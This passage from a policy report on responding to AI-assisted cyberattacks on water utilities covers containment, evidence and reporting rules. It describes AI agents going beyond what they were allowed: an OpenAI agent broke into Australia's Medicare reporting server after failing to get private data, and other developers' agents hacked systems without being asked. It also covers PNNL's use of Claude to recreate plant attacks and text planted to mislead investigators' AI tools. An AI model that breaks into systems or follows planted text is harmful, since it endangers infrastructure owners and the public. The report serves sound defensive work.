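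Cutting the connection stops an attacker from sending new commands, but it doesn't undo earlier ones. Malicious code already in the plant may run later, and an altered controller program will keep running. The original CI Fortify guidance therefore pairs isolation with rebuilding from trusted copies.

Daily operations also become less convenient. Braham's mayor, Nate George, said that nobody could change the treatment "unless you are physically there inside the plant", according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The public works department has two people, so every adjustment takes time from other work.

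Most of these drawbacks grow the longer systems stay isolated and the more connections are cut, which is a good reason to act in stages. The drawbacks of the first stage are small enough that many utilities could make it permanent, opening remote access only when they need it.

### Exercises and the PNNL trial

A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented incident, is the cheapest way to find gaps in a plan. Corman runs UnDisruptable27, a project that helps towns keep water flowing to their hospitals during a cyberattack. It brings together the utility, the hospital, emergency managers and town planners, probably for the first time in many towns. Participants have turned out to be wrong about their insurance and about whether neighbours could help in a crisis.

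To check whether valves turn and backups load, which discussion alone cannot show, the utility can choose a quiet day, put the plant in a safe state and disconnect it for one shift. Staff should time how long it takes to cut the connections, load a controller program onto a spare and reach everyone on the call list. They also need a way to stop the test safely.

AI can speed up exercises that imitate an attacker. In summer 2025, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a model water treatment plant it operates for CISA. The researchers built software that turned plain-language instructions into sequences of attack steps, and gave Claude ready-made tools for some of the steps. When a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, Claude switched to another known method. PNNL estimated that reconstructing the attack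 took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

The main benefit is that defenders can quickly repeat an attack. If they change a firewall rule, they can run the same attack again that afternoon to see whether the change worked. If each attack took several weeks, few teams would test a repair even once.

The estimate comes from PNNL itself and covers one task at one model plant. Claude did not shorten the time people need to agree on a plan, learn to operate equipment manually or repair what they find. The trial also relied on specialists and an expensive test site, which small utilities don't have. A national CERT could get more from the method by building test systems around the most common controllers in its country, then telling every owner which attacks worked and which defences stopped them.

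### What small utilities lack

The United States has about 53,000 community water systems. By Corman's count, only about 420 of them, or 0.8 percent, belong to the sector's main centre for sharing threat information. More than half of water operators expect to retire within ten years, taking with them much of the knowledge of how to run the systems manually.

State officials say they need more money, staff and federal support to protect water, energy and health care (Jones, 2026, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*). Corman told Congress in May that the federal programme of cybersecurity grants for states and towns was legally authorised but had no money. In Braham, George said another employee or new security technology would strain the budget.

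Four programmes offered help in 2026:

| Programme | Who runs it | What it offers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnDisruptable27 | Institute for Security and Technology, with charitable funding | Exercises, engineering help and some equipment | About 12 communities |
| Project Watershed 250, from August | White House and Texas Cyber Command | Free security tests and help with repairs | Texas water utilities, for six months |
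| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, from October | Anthropic | AI models, on-site engineers and threat research | Organisations that protect OT |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, from October | Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute | Free monitoring tools, installation and training | Up to 500 utilities with revenue under $100 million |

UnDisruptable27 started before the others and has the most concrete early result. In May it was midway through its pilots, and one community had just identified five engineering changes, one of which was new to the researchers. Corman had not yet reported whether the changes kept water flowing in a test.

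The three newer programmes have mostly announced partners and services so far, so it is too early to judge them. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) named 13 companies taking part in the Texas pilot at its launch. Sovada's *Claroty Public Sector, LLC Services Available Through Project Watershed 250* (2026) reports that the security company Claroty announced on 17 November, 11 weeks into the pilot, that it was in the first cohort of partners that would serve utilities. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* puts the number of public water systems in the state at more than 7,400 but gives no target for how many the pilot should help. A target would make it easier to tell in March whether the pilot had worked.

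The foundation has $10 million for up to 500 utilities, or about $20,000 each, according to *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026). Even if all 500 were community water systems, the money would reach fewer than one in 100 such systems.

When it launched its programme, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its earlier work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of infrastructure as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". In Braham, for example, a better model would not give the town a third person to cover a night shift.

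### Shared services, subsidies, mandates and mergers

Small utilities mainly need skilled people for a few days at a time, so shared services are the best starting point. Suppose one OT engineer costs $150,000 a year and works for 30 utilities. Each utility would pay $5,000 and get about seven working days. Braham would pay about $3 per resident, compared with $88 if the town hired the engineer alone. The engineer could also organise a shared store of spare controllers and verified programs. The main danger is that an attacker who compromises the engineer's account could reach all 30 plants, so the engineer should work on site or through connections that each utility opens itself.

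Subsidies work well for equipment. In August, Alpena Township's trustees postponed a decision on replacing 15 old modems for $14,495, or about $1.60 per resident. The new ones would support firewalls and accept connections only from approved addresses. A small grant could pay for a purchase like that immediately, but someone still has to configure and maintain the modems. Corman points out that the Cyber Readiness Institute, which ran a pilot with water utilities, found that free resources alone rarely improve operations.

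Mandates can prompt action from utilities that would otherwise do nothing. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reported that support for stricter oversight of US water utilities grew after the July attacks. A rule requiring every utility to run by hand for one shift a year would be easy to inspect and would test most of the preparations for isolation. But a two-person department could fail for lack of staff, so the government should offer the shared engineer before it issues fines.

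Mergers address the underlying problem of size, because a merged utility can employ its own security staff and fill more shifts. But mergers take years, and residents may resist losing control of their water. A merger could also make an attack worse if the new owner connects every plant to one control system. Alpena's supplier showed how a shared platform can spread a failure among otherwise independent utilities. A merged utility should therefore share staff and spare parts among its plants but keep each plant able to run alone.

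## Responding to an attack in which AI was used

A national CERT can respond to an AI-assisted attack in the same order as any other. It takes the first report, rates the severity, helps contain the intruder, collects evidence, looks for other victims, warns the public, helps restore the service and reviews what happened. The biggest change is that the team may have less time, because an intruder using an AI model may find a way to a plant's controls within hours. The team rarely needs to know early whether AI was involved, but it should ask AI developers to preserve their records as soon as it suspects AI was used.

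### First report and severity rating

The duty officer who takes the first call needs to know whether anyone is in danger, which services have failed, whether staff can run the plant by hand and whether the intruder may still have access. The caller doesn't need to explain how AI was used. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA asked victims of the Siemens attacks for little more than the time and place, the type of activity and equipment, the number of people affected and a contact, even though the attackers had used AI-written scripts.

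Utilities need to call the CERT sooner when an attacker may be using AI. If a utility notices an intruder on Friday night and waits until Monday to report it, an AI agent can work undisturbed for more than two days. The CERT therefore needs someone on duty at night who can advise a utility to disconnect without first calling a meeting.

The severity rating should depend on the danger to people, the effect on the service, the number of organisations affected and how close the intruder is to the controls. AI use should not raise it. A model that steals billing records is less dangerous than a person with a stolen password who changes a chlorine dose. But a rating goes out of date faster when the intruder works quickly, so the team should review it every hour or so on the first day.

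### Cutting access or watching the intruder

Once an operator finds an intruder, it can cut the intruder's access immediately or watch for a while to learn how far the attack has spread. Watching helps because if staff disconnect one machine and miss a second, the intruder can return through the second and now knows that someone has noticed. CISA's test attackers continued their attack after a security team had disconnected their first machines.

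Watching an intruder is more dangerous when the intruder works faster. If an intruder needs T hours on average to reach the control system and is equally likely to find the way at any moment, the chance of the intruder reaching it while defenders watch for w hours is 1 − e^(−w/T). For an intruder who needs five days on average, 12 hours of watching carries a risk of about 10 percent. For one who needs eight hours, the same 12 hours carries a risk of 78 percent, and defenders would have to stop watching after about 50 minutes to keep the risk at 10 percent.

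The eight-hour figure is only an illustration, but Dragos concluded from the Monterrey intrusion that AI shortens the time defenders have between a break-in to the office network and an attempt on the plant. An AI agent may also have opened several ways in at once, so a full search is more valuable even though there is less time to do it.

Most utilities can protect the plant and still collect some evidence by treating the two networks differently. They should cut the link to the plant at once, then watch the office network for a short, fixed period while technicians copy evidence and list the accounts in use. Leaving the office network connected only makes sense if someone is watching it continuously and can disconnect everything within minutes. A utility with no security staff should disconnect both networks immediately.

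Once the plant is safe, police or an intelligence service can reasonably ask to watch the attacker for longer in the office network. The operator should keep the final decision over its own plant, and all parties should agree on this in writing before an incident.

Staff should put safety before preserving evidence. If a chemical pump is running incorrectly, they should stop it even if that erases a trace of the intruder. The five US agencies warned that attackers who reach a controller could manipulate emergency shutdown systems and safety interlocks, which block dangerous actions. Crews should therefore cut power to a machine before working on it, in case an intruder starts it remotely. An intruder who relies on an AI model may also cause harm by accident, so staff should not assume the plant is safe because the intruder seems to have no wish to damage it.

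Disconnecting can be dangerous if the process depends on the link or if malicious code reacts to losing contact with the attacker. Before disconnecting, the plant's operations manager should put the process in a safe state or under manual control, unless the delay would be more dangerous. Staff should leave office computers switched on after unplugging them from the network, because their memory may hold evidence that disappears when the power goes off.

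Responders can make each of these decisions without proof that the intruder used AI. An intruder using ordinary scripts can also move quickly, and disconnecting the same network cable stops either kind of attack.

### Signs of AI use and what they prove

Most signs of AI use have ordinary explanations.

| Sign | Other explanation | Value as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Commands arrive faster than a person could type | Ordinary scripts do this too | Very weak |
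| The intruder works on many machines at once | A team, or a tool that repeats one task | Weak |
| Code is tidy, heavily commented or oddly named | A careful programmer, or copied code | Weak |
| A sensible new attempt follows each failure within seconds | A well-designed tool with several built-in methods | Moderate |
| An infected computer contacts an AI service | An employee uses that service | Moderate, if the times match the attack |
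| Investigators recover prompts and the model's replies | Someone planted them, or they belong to a security tester | Strong |

Dragos saw several signs of AI use in the Monterrey attack. The intruder stole data from several systems at the same time, and the main program had 49 modules and a boastful name that Claude had chosen. These details were suggestive, but the prompts and scripts from the attacker's servers were much better evidence.

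Recovered prompts can be much stronger evidence of AI use than fast commands, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 30 percent of intruders use an AI agent. Commands arrive at machine speed in 90 percent of those cases, but also in 60 percent of the others, because ordinary attackers use scripts. Seeing fast commands raises the chance that AI was involved from 30 to only 39 percent. If investigators recover prompts in 20 percent of AI cases and misleading ones in one in 1,000 other cases, finding prompts raises the chance from 30 to about 99 percent. Weak signs such as fast commands and activity on many machines at once add less together than they seem to, because an ordinary script often produces both.

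Even genuine prompts may not identify the attacker or show whether they could have carried out the attack without the model. A team that announces an "AI attack" on the first day may have to correct the claim later, and studying code style that day takes staff away from searching for the intruder's other accounts.

The best reason to settle early whether AI was used is that some evidence will not last. Machines overwrite their logs, and an agent that runs thousands of commands can fill them quickly. AI developers also delete records after a time. The team should therefore act on suspicion by copying logs, looking for prompts and agent settings, and asking likely developers to preserve their records. This wastes little effort if the suspicion proves wrong.

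Collecting the evidence otherwise works much as before, with two additional precautions. Clocks on different machines need to agree to the second, since an agent may take several steps within a minute. Attackers may also have planted text in recovered files to mislead any AI tools that investigators use to read them, so a person should check important findings against the original files.

### What an AI developer can supply

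If the intruder used a model running on the developer's servers, the developer may hold better evidence than the victim. It may have the account's email address, payment details and login locations. It may also have the prompts, the model's replies and the results of each command. These records can show which machines the intruder reached and which other organisations the same account attacked. A CERT usually needs the names of the other victims most urgently.

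These records also have gaps. The intruder may have used a stolen account or bought access from a reseller. A model's output may describe a success that never happened, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, so investigators need to check it against evidence on the victim's machines. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no prompts.

The developer can also block the account, which stops an agent that depends on the model for its next decision. But programs the model has already written will keep running, and the intruder may switch to another model. Blocking also alerts the intruder that the attack has been noticed. The operator and the developer should therefore act at the same time if they can, but neither should wait for the other while a plant is in danger.

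The developer needs the times of the attack, the addresses of the servers involved and any fragments of prompts to find the attacker's account. It can usually close the account under its own terms of service. Handing over a customer's prompts is legally harder, and the procedure depends on the country. US investigators can require a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order. The provider may also disclose records voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Congress wrote these rules for services such as email, and how they apply to some AI products is unsettled.

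A CERT in another country normally works through its police. The police can ask for urgent preservation of data through the 24-hour contacts kept by members of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. A formal request for the prompts can then take months, so the CERT should first ask for the facts it needs to protect people, such as the names of other targets.

None of this help is available when the intruder runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Investigators then depend on traces at the victim, records of internet traffic and whatever police find if they seize the attacker's server. A company that rented the intruder a server or hosted the open model for them may have records, but it may be in a country that won't cooperate.

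Sometimes the attack comes from the AI developer's own model. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a congressional hearing on hacks by models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others over the previous six months. In many of the reported cases, no human had asked the agent to break in. A CERT should ask the large developers early whether an unexplained agent is theirs, because the owner can stop it and has its logs. Such cases may be harder for police, because criminal liability under the main US hacking law requires intent to access a computer without authorisation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the hearing that such incidents "trace back to human decisions", such as how staff designed the test and which credentials they issued.

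### Finding other victims and warning the public

CERTs often look for other victims by searching for the exact malicious file found at the first victim. A model can rewrite that file for each target, so this search may miss most victims. The attacker's servers, the type of equipment and the sequence of actions are harder to vary. CISA rebuilt its reporting form in November partly to help identify related attacks. The new questions use the terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to record what the intruder did, so that analysts can connect incidents that look separate, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Similar techniques don't prove that the same person was responsible, particularly when many attackers use the same free AI framework.

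The CERT should warn owners of the same equipment within hours, before it has finished its analysis. The warning can include what is known, what staff should disconnect and when the next update will come.

After an attack on a water utility, residents mainly need to know whether the water is safe, whether they should boil it and when supply will return. The utility and the health authority should tell them. Their statement should not mention AI until the evidence is strong, since the use of AI doesn't change what residents should do. Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, the national incident response team or regulator can inform the public after consulting the operator, or require the operator to do so. This helps when the operator is embarrassed and would prefer to say nothing.

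### Restoring controllers whose displays may be false

Because the intruder may have falsified the readings on staff screens, engineers have to start with evidence from outside the control system, such as gauges on the tank, water samples tested by hand and the sound of a pump. They can then restore the controllers in this order:

1. Keep the process under hand control and save a copy of the suspect program as evidence.
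2. Rebuild the computer that engineers use to program the controllers. If it is still infected, it can corrupt each controller again.
3. Compare the controller's firmware, which is its built-in software, with a trusted copy, as the five US agencies advise. If there is any doubt, install a spare, because a compromised controller may misreport its own version.
4. Load the verified program and check its settings, including alarm limits and safety interlocks.
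5. Test the alarms and shutdowns while the equipment cannot move or release chemicals.
6. Return the controllers to service one at a time, and have staff compare screens with gauges for at least a day.
7. Restore outside connections last, and only those the plant needs.

An engineer would do nearly all of this after an attack that didn't use AI. But a model can easily make a slightly different change to every controller, so it would be unsafe to check one pumping station and assume that the other five are the same.

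The review team should work out when the intruder got in, when the first alarm sounded, when someone acted on it and when staff cut the connection. If the intruder reached the plant's gateway in three hours and staff took five to respond, the utility needs to respond faster, whatever tools the intruder used. The CERT should record its judgment on AI use and revisit it if a developer's records arrive later. It should also check for the intruder again after about a month, in case they kept a way back in.

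### Reporting deadlines in the EU, the United States and Singapore

The deadlines do not depend on whether the attacker used AI.

| | EU (NIS2) | United States (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators must report | Incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others | Qualifying incidents at covered organisations | Hacking, malicious software, interception and denial of service affecting CII or connected systems |
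| First report | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 2 hours after becoming aware, by phone |
| Fuller report | 72 hours after becoming aware | Updates when important new facts emerge | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | No fixed date | 30 days after the fuller report |
| Ransom payment | No separate deadline | 24 hours after paying | No separate deadline |

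Under European Union law, the national team also has a duty to reply to an early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and to offer technical help if the operator asks. If it suspects a crime, it must explain how to contact the police. Reporting an incident does not by itself increase the operator's liability, so operators have one less reason not to report. Because NIS2 covers incidents that *could* cause severe disruption, an operator may have to report an intruder who reached the plant's gateway but failed to get through.

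The reporting duties in CIRCIA, the 2022 US incident-reporting law, are not yet in force. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and on 1 October 2026 sent it to the White House, where it was still under review on 10 November, Mascellino reported. For now, only civilian federal agencies must report to CISA, although some operators must report to other bodies. One incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*.

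Voluntary sharing therefore remains important in the United States. In November, associations of infrastructure operators cited AI threats when they asked Congress to renew the country's cyber information-sharing law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

Singapore has the shortest deadlines. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Forms* page sets out the two-hour call and allows an email if the owner can't get through. The Singapore Government Gazette's *Cybersecurity (Critical Information Infrastructure) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) cut the deadline for further details from 14 days after the first report to 72 hours after the owner becomes aware of the incident.

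Owners normally include an incident on a separate system, unconnected to the CII, in a quarterly report if it does not disrupt the essential service. But they must report it within two hours if the public can see the effects, the intruder used a zero-day vulnerability, or they suspect an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and persistent attacker. Singapore introduced the duty to report suspected APTs after the UNC3886 attacks so that CSA could detect such attacks early and lead the response, according to Roy Choudhury in *Critical infrastructure owners required to immediately report cyberattacks*.

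AI makes that last test harder to apply. The regulations list chaining exploits and disarming protective measures as examples of an APT's advanced techniques, and a model may be able to do both for a beginner. Owners will probably report more attackers who turn out to be unskilled. That is acceptable, because a false alarm requires only a phone call and some checking by CSA.

A call within two hours can help the CERT stop a fast attack, while a report after 72 hours mostly helps it understand what happened. But a long form would take staff away from containment, so the first report should contain only what the operator already knows. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that the same incident may also require a report on stolen personal data, in both Singapore and the EU.

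### An invented 72-hour timeline

This example is fictional. Northmere Water, a regional utility in an EU country, has 140 staff and 180,000 customers. The last column also shows the deadlines the utility would face in Singapore, and in the United States if CIRCIA were in force and covered it.

| Time | What staff find | Decision and who makes it | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 03:00 | Failed logins at the plant's gateway, seconds apart, from an office computer | The shift supervisor cuts the link between the office and the plant | Reporting periods begin |
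| 03:15 | An intruder is active on four office computers | The head of IT watches for 45 minutes while copying evidence, then disconnects the office | |
| 04:00 | At one pumping station, the screen shows a fuller tank than the gauge; a forgotten mobile modem gave a second way in | The operations manager unplugs the modem and puts the station under hand control | |
| 04:30 | Water samples are normal | The chief executive phones the CERT, whose duty officer rates the incident as serious because the intruder reached a controller | Singapore: phone call by 05:00 |
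| 07:00 | The incident could have disrupted supply | The chief executive sends the early warning | EU: by 03:00 Sunday |
| 09:00 | An office computer holds prompts for a commercial AI model | The CERT asks the developer to preserve records; police begin a formal request | |
| 11:00 | Other utilities use the same modem supplier | The head of the CERT warns all of that supplier's customers | |
| 14:00 | The developer finds two more targets in the account's records | The developer blocks the account; the CERT phones both targets | |
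| 16:00 | Laboratory tests confirm that the water is safe | The chief executive and health authority inform residents | |
| Sunday 09:00 | The intruder copied a customer file | The data protection officer prepares a separate report | EU data protection law: by 09:00 Wednesday |
| Monday 15:00 | A replacement controller has passed its tests | The operations manager returns the station to automatic control, without the modem | |
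| Monday 18:00 | The team has a first account of the cause and effects | The chief executive sends the fuller report | EU, Singapore and US: by 03:00 Tuesday |

A shift supervisor makes the first decision because nobody senior is awake. Northmere must already have given that person written authority to disconnect, and must have tested that the plant can run without the link. Disconnecting was still not enough, because the modem bypassed the office network. Staff found this out only by comparing a screen with a gauge. If the samples had been doubtful, the health authority would have warned residents before dawn without waiting for the laboratory.

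Six hours after the first alarm, Northmere learns that the attacker used AI. By then it has made all its urgent containment decisions. The discovery mainly helps the two other targets.

### When dozens of small utilities call at once

A CERT that gave every caller a full response would soon have no staff free to take new calls. Suppose 60 small waterworks call in one day and a full response takes two people three days, or six staff-days. Responding to all of them would take 360 staff-days, or 30 days for a team of 12.

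A 15-minute call to each utility would take 15 hours in total, so two people could finish in a day. They should ask whether the water is safe, whether staff can run the plant by hand, whether anyone outside can still reach the controllers and who maintains them. If six utilities are in danger, full responses for them would take 36 staff-days, or three days for the whole team. The others can get the same written instructions, a group call with an engineer and a phone check the next day.

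Many calls at once, which AI agents make more likely, also suggest a common cause. If most of the callers have the same modem or contractor, one call to the supplier may protect more of them than 20 separate investigations. The CERT should look for such links in the first hour. It should also contact similar utilities that have not called.

The team can arrange extra help in advance through contracts with security companies, agreements with larger utilities and requests to CERTs abroad. Sector associations are useful because they already know the small operators. National Rural Water Association and CISA's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* shows how this worked during a week when attackers hit water systems in several states. The two organisations told every owner to take exposed controllers off the internet, including those connected through mobile modems. They referred utilities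 that needed help to their state's rural water association or CISA's regional office, but such referrals only work if someone there has time and knows industrial equipment.

European teams are allowed to handle mandatory reports before voluntary ones, but they should use this option carefully. A waterworks too small to fall under NIS2 can report only voluntarily, so a CERT that always put mandatory reports first might leave the weakest victims until last. It is better to rank reports by the danger to people.

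CISA has had to deal with the attacks of 2026 after losing much of its staff. In *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, Greig (2026) reported in August that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left since the start of the Trump administration. Industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator that the agency had become less responsive. The administration planned to hire about 300 people, but its proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 more posts.

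By September, about 250 prospective CISA employees were waiting for security clearance, with operational teams and regional staff as the priority (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The recruits were meant to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If all of them start, they will replace about a quarter of the people who left, and they will need time to learn the work.

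These totals don't show how many people can respond to an attack on a water plant, or how many such attacks CISA could handle at once. Members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the effect of the cuts. Until this is clear, US states should arrange their own help for small utilities and not count on a visit from CISA.

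## Working with AI safety institutes and AI developers

A national CERT usually learns about a dangerous new model later than the developer that trained it and the institute that tested it. In most countries, no law requires either to warn the CERT. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company took almost three months to tell the government. To hear sooner, a CERT needs an agreement with both before an incident happens.

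### What each side knows and needs

| | Sees first | Needs from the others | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Misuse of its own service, the abilities of unreleased models, the logs of its own agents | Times and server addresses from an attack, and a contact who will act on a warning | Within hours of an attack |
| AI safety institute | How models from different developers compare on the same test | Models to test with their safeguards off, and details of real plants and defences | Weeks before a release |
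| National CERT | Victims, exposed equipment, how long operators take to act | Names of other victims, and notice of new abilities that threaten local equipment | Hours in an attack, weeks before a release |

A developer may know that its new model can reprogram a common controller, but not that 400 waterworks in one country have that controller connected to the internet. The CERT may know about the 400 controllers but give them low priority because few attackers have the skill to exploit them. Someone has to put the two facts together to see that the problem is urgent.

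The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that developers have the clearest view of what their models can do. Developers no longer have the clearest view of open-weight models once people have downloaded them, so CERTs and institutes depend more on each other's evidence for those models.

### Exchanges that work and exchanges still on paper

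The joint test of Kimi K3, a foreign model, is a good example of cooperation between the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it available for download by 27 July. Although the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, they agreed on a public text and published their results on 23 July, within a week of the release. This gave CERTs about four days to prepare before the planned download date.

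In Britain, the NCSC reviewed the design of AISI's hardest cyber range. According to the Cabinet Office's October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilot projects have also used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Other parts of the announcement are still plans. The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and the government is considering how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British regulation, including no statutory powers to obtain models and no mandatory incident reporting.

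In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up a task force with NSA, the Department of Homeland Security (which includes CISA) and others to test models for national security risks. Little of the task force's work has become public. In June 2026, an executive order gave NSA the leading role in judging models' cyber abilities.

An international network of AI safety institutes, founded in 2024 by nine countries and the EU, has run joint tests of AI agents, including their cyber abilities. The tests help institutes compare methods, but the network is not an emergency channel. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats and worrying capabilities, which could help one company block an attacker whom another has banned. But this information doesn't automatically reach national CERTs, and the Chinese developers whose models were most common on the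 ARTEX servers are not members of the forum.

Singapore's AI safety institute is based at a university, while the country's cyber emergency team is part of the Cyber Security Agency. The government drew on its contacts with AI developers when it assessed Claude Mythos, but its October strategy of using the best available models for defence has mostly yet to be carried out.

China launched an association of existing research bodies in 2025 as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Since 2021, companies there have had to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The state therefore learns about flaws early, which helps its defenders and could also help its spies. Foreign CERTs have no comparable right to that information.

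### What the June 2026 executive order offers

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that provides for testing AI models before release and for a clearinghouse for software flaws. The NSA director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licence requirement.

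Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would slow the country's lead in AI. PBS reported that the 30 days were fewer than some in the industry had expected. But the period ends when trusted partners, rather than the public, get the model, so a utility or security company among those partners could have more time to prepare.

CISA, the American emergency team, helps design the framework and the benchmark, so it should hear about a dangerous model early. The order does not name CAISI and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role. Classifying the benchmark makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test and keeps attackers from learning which tasks a model can do. It also prevents a waterworks from reading the results, so CISA will have to turn them into advice it can share.

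The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm which are real, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. If it works, fewer maintainers will receive duplicate reports. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order set deadlines of 2 July for the clearinghouse and 1 August for the testing framework. In November The Information reported that officials would not release details of the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A foreign CERT therefore shouldn't assume that NSA has tested a new model, or that it would share a worrying result.

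### Countries without access to the strongest models

According to Mondaq, Anthropic widened access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day of the order. Canada's Cyber Centre takes part in Project Glasswing, but Singapore had no direct access in May. Even countries with access can lose it, as US allies did under the June export order.

Australian officials have argued that most government agencies can stay protected without the most advanced AI models, as iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported. The Protective Security Policy Framework's advisory, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, warns of a "vulnerability storm" as frontier AI makes old systems and weak security more dangerous, and points agencies to the country's standard security measures.

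This is good advice for a water utility, which doesn't need Mythos to take a controller off the internet. It is less convincing for a national CERT. Without access to a new model, the CERT can't check whether the model is competent with the controllers its country uses, and foreign testers may never have tried it on them.

Such a CERT still has several options:

- Ask a foreign institute to test a model on a copy of local equipment. The CERT can offer incident data and knowledge of the equipment in return.
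- Test a strong open-weight model itself, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Ask developers for a briefing before each major release, even if they won't provide the model.
- Share engineers and a test site with neighbouring countries that use the same equipment.

Open-weight models are the only one of these options that another government can't withdraw, so a CERT should learn to use one even if it has a good relationship with a developer.

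### What a missing notification rule cost Australia

In June an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching Australian medical spending. After failing to get private data from a health institute, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI and the government found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

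In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), Stone calculated the first two delays in the table. The third comes from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Delay | Length | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
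| OpenAI did not notice the breach | 54 days, to 11 August | Live monitoring of agents with internet access |
| OpenAI knew but did not tell the government | 30 days, to 10 September | A legal deadline |
| The warning did not reach the national cyber coordinator or the AI Safety Institute | 9 days | A named contact and a rule on whom to tell |

A rule requiring notice within 72 hours would have cut 27 days from a total of 93. The largest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found only in a later review covering billions of test and training runs. A notification rule therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents closely enough to notice a break-in.

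The 30 days of silence were still dangerous, because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it to run commands on a government server without an account or password. OpenAI knew this, but the server's owner did not. If the server had controlled pumps, the silence could have endangered people.

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Stone reports that the company had about 75 staff in Australia and a firm of registered lobbyists, so it could have found a better contact. The government was slow too. The agency's cyber team treated the email as an ordinary vulnerability report, and PM&C found that incident procedures designed for malicious attacks did not suit a new kind of event.

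Officials also had to investigate the damage at public expense. Stone asked how much staff time the investigation had taken, but nobody could tell him. A CERT should record those hours from the first day, to recover the expense and to show legislators how much late notice costs.

Australia plans to legislate in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. In the meantime, OpenAI has promised money for cyber defence and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). PM&C recommends that the government work with the task force and explore exchanging staff with AI companies.

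### What developers must report in California, New York and the EU

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Applies to | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
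| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who gets the report | The state's emergency services office | New York State | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Must the developer tell the victim? | No | No | No |

The EU's deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents come from the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Fortune (2026) attributed the code's limits of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents, to Article 55 of the Act, which sets no numerical deadline.

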